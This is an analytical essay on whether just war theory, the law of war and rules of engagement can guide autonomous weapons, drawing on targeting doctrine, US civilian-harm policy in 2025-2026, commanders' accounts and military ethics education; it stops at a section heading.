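# Can Just War Theory Guide Autonomous Weapons? Moral Theory, Military Ethics Education and Rules of Engagement

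## What are just war theory, the law of war and rules of engagement?

Just war theory is a body of moral argument about when a political community may go to war and how its forces may fight. Theologians and philosophers have developed it since Augustine in the fifth century, and it remains the main Western account of when killing in war is justified. Two other sets of norms apply to many of the same decisions. The law of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, consists of the binding treaties and customs on conduct in war. Rules of engagement are orders from a state's authorities on when, where and how its military may use force. They are often more restrictive than the law of war.

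Different people write just war theory, the law of war and rules of engagement, for different purposes, and the three change at very different speeds. They are easy to confuse because they agree on the plainest cases. A soldier who shoots a prisoner does moral wrong, commits a war crime and disobeys orders. The differences matter for an autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on, because its designers and users have to decide which norms it should follow.

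| | Just war theory | Law of war | Rules of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Theologians, philosophers, military thinkers | States, through treaties and settled practice | One state's political and military authorities |
| Purpose | To judge whether a war, or a killing in war, is morally justified | To limit suffering in war, whichever side is in the right | To fit the use of force to policy and mission, within the law |
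| Binding force | Conscience and argument; no court enforces it | Binds states and individuals; serious breaches are war crimes | Binds as a military order, even where the law would permit more |
| Speed of change | Centuries, with no final text | Decades between major treaties | Weeks, sometimes days |

### The moral criteria

Theorists divide just war theory into jus ad bellum, which concerns the decision to go to war, and jus in bello, which concerns conduct within it. Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Officer at Work*, a chapter of a handbook for American officers, use a grammatical comparison from the philosopher Michael Walzer. The ad bellum judgement uses an adjective (this is a just war) and the in bello judgement uses an adverb (the army is fighting it justly).

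Most versions of just war theory include six ad bellum criteria. The war must have a just cause, which means a reason grave enough for war, and the standard case is defence against armed attack. Only a competent authority may start the war, and it must act with right intention rather than from a concealed motive. The war must have a reasonable probability of success. It must also be proportionate as a whole, so that the harm it does doesn't exceed the good it achieves. War must be a last resort, after peaceful means have failed or when they look unlikely to work. Some of this is close to ordinary strategic planning. Swain and Pierce give the example of President Eisenhower, who stayed out of the 1956 Hungarian rising against Soviet occupation. He probably calculated that the risk of nuclear war outweighed any good that American troops could do in Budapest, and an ethicist weighing proportionality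 would probably have agreed.

The in bello principles are the ones that bear on a weapon. Distinction is the rule that forces may aim attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives such as ammunition dumps or gun positions. Moral writers often call it discrimination. It governs what an attacker aims at and does not forbid every civilian death. The sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria held that one may never kill the innocent intentionally, though their incidental deaths may sometimes be permissible. Echols and Schwartz, in *The Just War Tradition in a Modern LSCO Environment*, trace today's principles back to that argument. (They are US Army majors, one of them a chaplain, and the initials stand for large-scale combat operations.)

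Proportionality limits those incidental deaths. In its legal form, it prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. "Expected" and "anticipated" tie the judgement to what the attacker could know beforehand, so the outcome alone neither proves nor excuses a breach. The American counterinsurgency manual of 2007, which Swain and Pierce quote, applies the principle by weighing the loss of civilian lives and property against the harm the targeted insurgent could do if he escaped. If he matters little, the manual calls for holding back or finding another means.

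Definitions of proportionality vary. Swain and Pierce weigh an operation's likely harm against the good it is likely to accomplish, which is broader than military advantage. The ethicist Anthony Hartle, whom Echols and Schwartz quote, compares the amount of force with the specific objective. Dropping a very large bomb on a lone sniper in an empty desert would arguably fail Hartle's test, but there would be no civilian harm to weigh under the legal test. An experienced officer may never notice the difference, but a programmer would have to because each version requires different inputs.

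Military necessity permits the measures needed to defeat the enemy, so long as the law of war does not otherwise prohibit them. It also rules out destruction that serves no military purpose. Echols and Schwartz regard it as the most abused of the legal principles. It is easy to abuse because a commander convinced that victory depends on an act will call the act necessary. American army doctrine lists it with four other principles: distinction, proportionality, humanity (no needless suffering) and honour (a measure of fairness towards the enemy, including no breaches of trust).

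The duty of precaution requires an attacker to take feasible steps to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. These include choosing weapons and timing that endanger fewer civilians, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Modern treaty law gave this duty its detailed form, but moral theory contains similar ideas. In a 1980 essay that Swain and Pierce discuss, Walzer argued that an officer answers to superiors and subordinates and also "outward", to everyone whose life his activities affect.

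Political leaders, who decide on war, are mainly responsible for the ad bellum principles, and the military, who conduct it, for the in bello ones. Swain and Pierce argue that each group also shares some of the other's responsibility, since generals advise on feasibility, cost and risk before a war starts, and politicians supply the means and guidance that shape rules of engagement afterwards. The division is sharper for soldiers in the field, whom Echols and Schwartz describe as trusting that their leaders have applied the ad bellum principles properly and concentrating on how they fight.

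Philosophers disagree about whether soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to kill each other. Walzer defends the traditional view that they do, whichever side's cause is just. This is called the moral equality of combatants. Jeff McMahan is the leading defender of the revisionist view that whether a person may be killed in war depends on that person's moral responsibility for an unjust threat, so soldiers fighting for an unjust cause do not generally share that right.

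### From moral tradition to law

For most of its history, just war thinking was both law and morality. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose treatise on war and peace appeared in 1625, drew on scripture, Roman law and natural right without carefully separating them. The modern legal texts begin in the nineteenth century. In 1863, during the American Civil War, President Lincoln issued General Orders No. 100, which the law professor Francis Lieber had drafted. Some passages are moral teaching, such as the statement that men who take up arms in public war "do not cease on this account to be moral beings". The order also contained practical rules on prisoners, poison and the sparing of unarmed citizens, and it became a model for the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 on the methods of war. A parallel series of treaties began at Geneva in 1864 with one on the care of wounded soldiers. It came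 to include the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners and civilians, and the Additional Protocols of 1977. The first Protocol set out detailed rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Over time, the law of war stopped depending on whose cause is just. Lieber's code already required a captor to treat prisoners by the ordinary rules even if he thought their government an unjust aggressor, and the 1977 protocol applies to all parties regardless of the causes of the conflict. Nearly every belligerent believes it is in the right, so protections reserved for the just side would soon protect nobody. The law on when states may go to war (jus ad bellum) is now mainly in the United Nations Charter of 1945, which bars states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A government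 can therefore start an illegal war that its soldiers fight lawfully, or the reverse.

The law of war also became independent of just war theory because states negotiate it. The United States signed the first 1977 protocol but never ratified it, while most of its allies did, so troops in one coalition can be under different treaties, though customary law binds them all on the main principles. Moral arguments don't depend on ratification in this way. But the law can be enforced, and an American service member who violates it can face a court-martial. Rules of engagement then turn the law into orders for a particular operation, and they may be stricter than the law but never more permissive.

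### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from a policy document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines one as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A system still qualifies if an operator is watching and can override it, as long as it can attack without the operator's input.

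Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The definition above dates from the January 2023 revision, and another is due. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite, including one that shortens testing or limits commanders' human judgement. The 90 days ran out in early September. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), in a draft dated November 3, still quoted the 2023 wording as the American definition and as the clearest example of what they call the standard view.

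Weapons that meet that wording have been in service for decades, and it does not require artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood count landmines, which select a victim by the pressure of a foot or a wheel, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar signals. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, adds the US Navy's Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome missile interceptor and the automatic sentry gun, which fires on whatever moves inside its zone. A person may be able to intervene with these weapons, but they act so much faster than a person that supervision can be impractical.

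Critics find the definition too broad or too narrow, depending on their purpose. Lundgren and Wood object that, read literally, it covers combat dogs and perhaps human soldiers. The CSIS paper would extend it to the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets, even when a separate drone delivers the explosive. British doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which allowed the Ministry of Defence to say that it had no autonomous weapons. A United Nations expert group has agreed on wording close to the American definition, but limited to engagements that result in loss of life.

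Where a weapon is used matters more morally than what it is called. An interceptor firing at a missile over open sea will rarely have a civilian in its path, and its users can settle questions about distinguishing civilians from military targets before they turn it on. If a weapon searches for people in a town, those questions arise with every target.

### A mortar team beside a clinic

Suppose a drone's camera shows three people and what looks like a mortar tube on waste ground thirty metres from a clinic. They have not fired. A patrol is due on the road below within the hour, and its commander could strike first with artillery.

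A just war theorist would ask whether killing these three people, and possibly some patients, is justified at all. A traditionalist would consider whether the three are combatants, and would give the same answer for either army. A revisionist would also ask which side has the unjust cause and how far the three are responsible for the threat they pose. Both would ask how much danger the patrol should accept to protect the patients. Echols and Schwartz describe an infantry leader who faces this choice when a machine gun fires from a building that may hold civilians. The leader can level the building with tank rounds or send a squad inside.

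A military lawyer would set aside the cause of the war and first ask whether the tube on camera is really a mortar and whether the people in view are its crew. If so, they are a lawful target, and the clinic next to them keeps its protection. The lawyer then needs an estimate of the harm to patients and staff to judge whether it is excessive relative to the advantage of removing the mortar. The lawyer also needs to know whether a smaller warhead, a different angle or a short wait would reduce that harm.

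The commander has to know what the orders permit. Rules of engagement might, for example, forbid artillery within 200 metres of a medical site unless brigade headquarters approves. The patrol's commander could not then fire on his own authority, even if the lawyer's reasoning was sound. Next week headquarters might cut the distance to 20 metres or let him decide, without changing whether the strike is lawful or moral. On McMahan's view, a strike that is lawful and approved by headquarters may still be wrong if the side making it is the aggressor.

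Officers learn just war theory, and Swain and Pierce want newly commissioned ones to have internalised its in bello half before they come under fire. But the rules officers must obey are the law and their orders, and official texts on autonomous weapons refer to the same two. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* says that the people who use these weapons must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. A Senate committee's draft defence bill, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes, would require the systems themselves to comply with much the same list, and neither list includes just war theory.

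Yet the texts that do appear there depend on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which a human officer interprets using training, experience and conscience. An autonomous weapon above the clinic would need more definite criteria for what counts as a mortar crew, how much risk to the patients is too much, and when to hold fire and call a person. The law and the orders do not fully specify these criteria, and it is not clear that a moral theory can.

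## How do commanders decide whether to use force?

A commander considering an attack works mostly from orders. Headquarters sets the mission and the rules of engagement, often provides a lawyer to explain them, and keeps some decisions for itself. Within those limits, the commander must judge who the people in view are and what an attack would do to anyone near them.

States generally classify the rules of engagement they use in real operations, so public knowledge comes largely from training material and American documents. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) avoids this secrecy by providing a set of rules that belongs to no country. Officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States drafted it. They had found that people came to multinational courses either knowing little about the subject or knowing a national set of rules they could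 not share.

### What rules of engagement contain

The Sanremo handbook lists numbered rules, grouped in series by activity, and the planners of an operation choose from them. Series 20 covers force used to accomplish the mission. Rule 20A permits only non-deadly force, while 20C permits deadly force as well. Many rules have a blank, marked "SPECIFY", for a weapon, a distance, a nationality or a kind of conduct. Some subjects are compulsory, including self-defence and the protection of other people, so a drafter who wants to rule them out has to do so expressly. The planners then compare the whole set with the mission's tasks and fix any rule that would stop the troops from doing their job. Soldiers usually see only a short version, often on a pocket card.

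The law sets the outer limits on force, and policy and operational aims usually narrow them. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for its lawyers, a government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to keep a conflict from escalating. It may also restrict a unit on exercise abroad to self-defence, to make clear that the unit is there to train. The purpose is seldom clear from the rule itself. For example, a ban on artillery within 200 metres of a clinic could come from the legal duty of precaution or from a minister's concern about news coverage. An officer who knows the reason can better judge when to ask for an exception.

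The American standing rules date from June 2005 and were still current when the 2020 handbook came out. The defence secretary approves them and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. The rules separate self-defence from force used to accomplish a mission. Unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, whatever restrictions apply to the mission. For other uses of force, commanders can request or add "supplemental measures". Those reserved for the president, the defence secretary and the senior commanders of each region mostly permit something otherwise restricted, while those that lower commanders can add are all restrictive.

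Whether a commander may take an action that the rules of engagement don't mention depends on the system the rules belong to. Under the Sanremo handbook, a commander must assume that there is no authority for the action beyond self-defence. An American commander may generally use reasonable force and any available weapon or tactic, unless someone has restricted them. Countries also differ on whether rules of engagement are binding orders or only guidance. Officers learn their own system's defaults in training, but an autonomous weapon's designers would have to choose a default and build it in.

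### From the mission to the attack

Suppose the patrol's commander in the earlier example wants to fire on the mortar team beside the clinic. He starts with the mission, which is assigned in the operation order, not the rules of engagement. The order usually also includes what the senior commander wants to achieve. If the purpose of the patrol is to reassure the town, waiting an hour may serve that purpose better than a lawful strike.

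The commander then needs authority to attack these particular people. If the responsible American authority has declared their force hostile, troops may attack them simply for belonging to it. Otherwise, troops may attack them only if they commit a hostile act or demonstrate hostile intent.

When the authority to use force rests on who people are, the main difficulty is positive identification, establishing that the target is what the attacker thinks it is. When it rests on conduct, someone has to judge intentions. Cole and colleagues define hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force, and require evidence of both capability and intention. They give examples, such as aiming a weapon, closing to within range or ignoring a warning, but say "no checklist" settles the matter. Troops can also test a suspect by calling out, changing course or firing a warning shot, but a drone above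 a mortar crew can do little of this. "Imminent" is also imprecise. Under the American definition it need not mean immediate, so three people setting up a mortar an hour before a patrol arrives might be showing hostile intent.

The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) says that many soldiers, commanders and military lawyers deployed with a dated and incomplete understanding of individual self-defence. It partly blames imprecise definitions in the 2005 standing rules.

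Cole and colleagues provide a model checklist for planned attacks. The left column below condenses it, and the right column gives what a commander would need in order to answer each question.

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Do the rules or orders give authority to attack? | The orders |
| 2. Is the target on a no-strike or restricted list? | The list |
| 3. Does it contribute effectively to the enemy's military action? | Intelligence and military judgement |
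| 4. Would destroying or neutralising it now bring a definite military advantage? | Military judgement |
| 5. Is the attack likely to harm civilians or civilian objects? | An estimate |
| 6. Do the rules permit any such harm? | The orders |
| 7. Would another target bring the same advantage with less risk to civilians? | Military judgement and an estimate |
| 8. Has the attacker taken all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods? | Judgement of what is feasible |
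| 9. Have civilians had an effective warning, if circumstances permit one? | Judgement of the circumstances |
| 10. Would the harm be excessive relative to the military advantage? | Weighing one against the other |

An attacker who gets through all ten questions may proceed, but must keep watching and reassess if anything changes. Only questions 1, 2 and 6 have answers already written down. Question 10 is the hardest to reduce to a procedure. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* calls it highly subjective, because it compares two unlike things that are each hard to measure, and calls the duty of precaution the more protective rule in practice.

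A commander who answers no to question 5 goes straight to permission to attack, past the questions on precautions, warnings and excessive harm. If the estimate is too low, the commander can therefore skip most of the protections. Defense Daily recounts a similar case from Mosul in March 2017. An American aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building. By the Pentagon's account, the bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. The records conflict on whether the general's superiors had information suggesting a high risk to civilians.

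Military lawyers help write the rules, brief them and advise on particular strikes, but the commander makes the decision and is responsible for it. Some decisions must be made by someone more senior. A rule in the Sanremo format can be "retained", which means troops cannot use it until a named commander activates it, for one case or for a set period or area. The brigade's control over artillery near the clinic works this way.

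Review after a strike is the weakest step in the public record. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that ground investigations in Afghanistan ended in 2015 and that nobody had since checked predicted deaths against actual ones. If he is right, commanders get little reliable feedback on whether their estimates are too high or too low.

### Estimating and limiting civilian deaths

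The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a later edition, sets out a five-level American method for estimating collateral damage. The analyst first checks for protected people and objects within the area a weapon could affect, and goes further only if the concern remains. At the next three levels, the analyst considers precision-guided weapons, then the match between weapon and target, then refinements that could reduce the effect. At the fifth level, the analyst estimates casualties from tables of population density. Regional commands also keep no-strike lists of places such as hospitals and religious sites.

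Combatant commanders have to apply the method when they assess proportionality, but it only estimates harm and does not show how much harm a target is worth. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, presents collateral damage estimation as a decision aid, not a restrictive framework. The inputs can also be poor. Garlasco recalled using historical census figures for Iraq in 2003. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to produce statistics isolating the effect of one tool. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a civilian casualty study for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said the Pentagon needed such statistics because actual results differed from predictions.

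For some years American commanders also compared the estimate with a set number, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike was likely to kill more civilians than the cut-off, the commander had to get approval from a higher authority. The cut-off did not determine whether a strike was lawful.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily how the threshold originated. On October 7, 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, he was running the cell that controlled an armed Predator drone. The drone found a man the team identified as the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, with four people around him. A lawyer at the regional headquarters in Florida said that the four might be civilians and that the general in charge could not shoot. Gersten insisted they were bodyguards, the lawyer replied that he couldn't prove it, and Omar drove away. Months later, the command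 held a conference to decide in advance how many civilian casualties were acceptable, so that commanders could answer such objections. Gersten was a participant with a grievance, and the lawyer's version might be different. But his story suggests that the threshold began partly as a way to overcome lawyers' objections to strikes, and only later became a restraint.

The limit varied a lot. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. Gersten said that a target such as Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30, while a low-level commander would have had a value of zero. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes choosing the number as a mix of strategy, law and subjective assessment, with higher estimates of civilian deaths requiring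 approval from more senior commanders.

Gersten was later a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, where he sometimes needed permission for strikes that might kill as many as 15 civilians. To get it, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Gersten said Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". This suggests that the threshold did little to stop a strike once an officer had asked for permission, though it may have prevented some strikes that officers never asked about. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower thresholds led to better outcomes for civilians.

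The United States dropped the cut-off values in 2018. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had not found them effective or useful. For a given operation, a state could still adopt the Sanremo handbook's option to prohibit attacks likely to kill a specified number of people, or any civilians at all. Operational rules are usually secret, so a force may have a threshold that it hasn't published.

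### American policy in 2025 and 2026

After the cut-offs ended, the Pentagon turned to staff and procedures to reduce civilian harm. Its 2022 action plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. Specialists joined the regional commands, where they studied civilian life around possible targets and sometimes argued against planned strikes.

Much of this stopped soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut 65% of the staff, keep only one small office or abolish the programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Nine chose the 65% cut, the smallest of the three, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth instead cut the programme from a little under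 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command, which had wanted to keep its 16 specialists and had said it needed at least nine, had one by the start of the war with Iran in February 2026.

In the same period, the administration fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and loosened limits on commanders who order airstrikes and raids outside conventional battlefields (The Intercept, 2025). *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the administration had lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Hegseth later told hundreds of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

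The effects of these changes are less clear. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths from its operations in 2025, a count that excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. Early accounts of the military's investigation blamed outdated intelligence. Senators and humanitarian groups asked whether the staff cuts had contributed. They may have, since the missing staff's job included checking for civilians, but the public evidence does not settle the question.

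The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by May 2026 the department might not be complying with a civilian casualty policy that federal law requires, because its work on the programme had stalled. The department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025, but some progress was later reversed. It had stopped funding a data platform and holding steering committee meetings, although Hegseth had announced no formal decision. The department's policy chief rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan for compliance.

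By then the Pentagon was already considering a partial revival. An April 2026 memo to Hegseth proposed a reduced programme with 70 full-time staff, and the regional commanders supported it. In July, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. At the end of August the Pentagon was still only exploring a partial restoration, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (WNMU-FM, 2026). *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that in September the United States sent no delegation to a multinational meeting on civilian protection at NATO headquarters. The meeting was part of an effort that the United States had helped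 to found.

The treaty rules on distinction and proportionality did not change during these 20 months. An autonomous weapon programmed in 2024 with that year's approval levels and target categories could have been out of date by the following spring, even if its legal limits were still correct.

### Two commanders' decisions

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls that radio intercepts showed the enemy tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the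 decision and the responsibility were his.

Ramos doesn't describe his rules of engagement, but he seems to have had the authority to fire. His platoon was already fighting, and nobody had to ask permission from above. Under the rules, he still had to judge whether the people in the scopes were the enemy. The intercepts were good evidence that enemy fighters were nearby, but they didn't prove that the snipers were seeing those fighters. The three reports agreed, but they were less conclusive than they must have seemed after twenty hours of combat.

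He concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in ground combat, because machines compute but do not judge. His own case is awkward evidence for this, since human judgement failed. He accepts that software might have changed the outcome by comparing sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and he wants machines to inform the decision without making it. But an autonomous weapon could have made the same mistake if all the reports it received had agreed, as his did.

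David Deptula had almost the reverse problem, because he knew exactly what the targets were. Deptula, now a retired Air Force lieutenant general, commanded the coalition that enforced a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Iraqi forces put surface-to-air missile systems next to mosques and other sites protected by the law of war, expecting that the coalition would not attack them there. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula explains that he ordered attacks with inert bombs. He told Defense Daily that these were 500-pound bombs filled with cement, and that the order astonished his aircrews. Their impact could wreck a launcher without an explosion that would damage the building beside it.

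The rules left less to judgement in this case. The missile systems were military targets but the mosques were not, and Deptula writes that the coalition could not lawfully have used explosive weapons. Someone probably still had to judge that the expected damage was too great, because the law allows some incidental damage, and Deptula himself stresses elsewhere that a strike can be lawful when civilian deaths are nearly certain. The duty of precaution required him to look for a less harmful means, but he had to think of using concrete himself. He now argues that autonomous weapons will make such precision easier, and opposes banning them.

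Neither Ramos nor Deptula describes reasoning from just war theory or any other explicit moral theory. Ramos writes about trusting his men and taking responsibility, while Deptula writes about the law and the effect he wanted. Gersten, who made many more of these decisions than either account covers, told Defense Daily that when there was no time for discussion, commanders relied on the law of armed conflict and their sense of proportionality.

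These accounts show that an officer can describe a hard decision in full without mentioning a theory, but not how often officers use one. All three men are American, and Ramos and Deptula picked the episodes years afterwards to support opposite positions on autonomous weapons. Interviews with many officers from several armed forces soon after particular strikes would be much better evidence. A short memoir may also leave out reasoning too familiar to mention. Deptula's concern for the mosques fits the principle of distinction, which he may have absorbed in training long before he had to apply it.

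## What does military ethics education add to the rules?

Deptula may have learned to care about mosques from a legal briefing, a values course or older officers, all of which armed forces use to prepare people for decisions like his. Military ethics education is the part of this preparation that covers values, moral reasoning and the principles behind the rules. In *Military Ethics Education*, Whetham (2023) expects this education to inform the judgement that the law leaves to an officer. He also separates training, which covers what to do in a particular situation, from education, which should help in situations that nobody trained for.

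### What the teaching is for

People who teach military ethics have at least four aims. They want soldiers to follow the rules, have good character, reason well when the rules don't cover a situation, and be able to live with what they have done. One course may serve all four, but they can conflict.

Soldiers who know a rule may still not follow it. Butler (2026), in *The Eyes of the World are Upon You*, reprints a sample rules of engagement card from the US Marine Corps school for new officers. Under its rules, Marines must be reasonably certain of a target before firing, spare anyone who has surrendered, and not strike hospitals or mosques except in self-defence. Butler, an Army chaplain who specialises in ethics, thinks the card is useful but calls it naive to assume that Marines who carry it understand it, see the reasons for it or will keep to it. He says the rules give the "what?" but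 not the "why?". The Marine Corps document that contains the card lists political, military and legal purposes for rules of engagement, but no ethical one.

Butler wants leaders to supply the reasons, and his model is General Eisenhower's Order of the Day for the Normandy landings. The 237-word order went to about 175,000 personnel, in print and by radio. Eisenhower told them what they were fighting for and that "the eyes of the world" were on them. Butler reads the order as a just war message, and it does state a cause. But it gives little guidance on conduct and doesn't mention prisoners or the French civilians in the path of the invasion, so soldiers still needed other orders on how to conduct themselves.

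The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale distinguished between two aims of military ethics education. The functional aim is to produce soldiers who behave well in their role, and the aspirational aim is to make them better people. Olsthoorn (2021), in *Military Virtues for Today*, sees many armed forces moving towards the aspirational aim, mainly because they think a bad person is unlikely to make a morally good soldier. Olsthoorn also reports the criticism that rules have little effect when nobody is watching. This is a practical argument for the aspirational aim, since a soldier of good character should behave well even then.

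Most forces pursue this aim through lists of values. The Royal Navy lists commitment, courage, discipline, respect for others, integrity and loyalty, and Whetham finds very similar lists around the world. Gray reports in *Military Virtue in Practice* that in September 2024 the head of the Australian Army ordered a review of the profession that included instilling a "virtue ethic".

Olsthoorn objects that most traditional military virtues serve the organisation and one's colleagues, and do little to limit how soldiers treat civilians. Even "respect" often means respect for other soldiers. When it does extend to outsiders, it can mislead. In Afghanistan, Western troops regularly saw powerful men keeping boys whom they sexually abused. One soldier recalled that mission training never covered the subject, but taught that troops must respect local culture. The practice was illegal in Afghanistan,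 and most Afghans thought it immoral. A word such as "respect" therefore needs as much interpretation as "excessive" does in the law.

Character may also influence conduct less than ethics teachers hope. Olsthoorn cites psychological research suggesting that circumstances such as exhaustion, peer pressure and dehumanising talk matter more. He doesn't accept the strongest version of this claim, since many participants in the famous obedience experiments resisted, and trained soldiers may be harder to sway than students. Whetham, who contributed to the Australian inquiry into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan, warns that a bad situation can undermine people of strong character. Both want soldiers to learn about these pressures before they face them.

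The third aim, teaching people to reason about cases that the rules don't settle, is the closest to philosophy. Whetham's centre produces a pack of playing cards with 52 questions for soldiers to discuss on the firing range or between tasks. One question is whether necessity is ever a reason to break the laws of war, and another is whether soldiers can refuse to serve if they disagree with their government's decisions. Each card links to further reading because the designers thought that a question alone would not teach much. Whetham said in an interview for The Forge (2026), an Australian defence education website, that ethicists have to be useful to practitioners. When they have no concrete answer, he said, they should explain why the question is hard and help work out what to do in the meantime.

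Moral reasoning can conflict with the prompt obedience an army needs. *A Pedagogy of Military Ethics* describes the character education of American enlisted personnel as mainly a system of rules, rewards and punishments meant to instil immediate obedience. It cites research that found no improvement in moral reasoning after initial training. Whetham thinks reasoning and obedience are compatible. Some dangers demand an instant response, but in his view people too often use discipline as an excuse for not listening when there is time. Even the strictest professional force expects its members to refuse an order to commit a war crime, so it has to teach them enough to recognise one.

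The fourth aim concerns moral injury, which is lasting psychological harm from doing or witnessing something that violates a person's deepest moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay traces one form of it to a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. In *Renewed Moral Ownership*, Garlock, also a chaplain, applies this to American soldiers who hear constant argument over whether their missions are just. His examples include deployments to the Mexican border and to American cities, and strikes on alleged drug traffickers. Because soldiers cannot fully know why their government is using force, he recommends the division of responsibility that Echols and Schwartz describe, in which soldiers trust those who decide on war and take full responsibility for their own conduct.

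The second half of Garlock's advice is sound whatever one thinks of the war. The first half is weaker, and one of his own examples counts against it. He quotes a Vietnam veteran from Shay's work whose patrol found at daylight that it had killed fishermen and children. Superiors told the men not to worry, and medals followed, but the reassurance was part of the injury. A revisionist such as McMahan would also say that trusting the government may excuse a soldier without making the killing right. Garlock admits that the intentions behind a use of force may not be wholly just, so a justification that protects a soldier's peace of mind could still be false.

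It is also unclear whether ethics teaching protects soldiers psychologically. Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, expect it to help overall but warn that greater moral awareness could leave some soldiers more vulnerable, at least at first. Air University's *Ethical Performance and Moral Injury*, a list of research topics for American officers, includes the relationship between ethics training and moral injury as an open question.

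### How much of it is just war theory

Whetham divides the subject into three areas. One covers the virtues and standards of the individual, and another covers the relationship between the armed forces and society, including the limits of obedience. The third covers the laws and principles that govern military work, when and against whom to use force, and how states decide on war. Just war theory belongs mainly to this third area, so it shares part of the syllabus with the law of war.

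Officers at staff colleges can encounter just war theory directly. The US Army's Command and General Staff College held an ethics symposium in March 2026, and the Simons Center's *Civil-Military Relations Since World War II* (2026) collects 11 of the papers. Six have "just war" in their titles, and Garlock's discusses it at length. Most of the presenters were chaplains working as ethicists at Army schools, according to the CGSC Foundation's *2026 CGSC Military Ethics Symposium* (2026). The papers show what interests these specialists but are poor evidence of what a private learns. Butler says that a just war framework for use on operations is difficult to find.

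Some military writers want more ethics education. A paper on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that the just war tradition gives soldiers a vocabulary for analysing what they experience on the battlefield and when they come home. There is less agreement about who should teach it. Robinson (2007), in *Ethics Training and Development in the Military*, describes a workshop where representatives of ten countries' armed forces discussed whether officers, chaplains, lawyers or academic philosophers were best suited to the job. The choice probably affects the content, since a lawyer will tend to teach the treaties and a chaplain the tradition behind them.

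### A training session in Iraq

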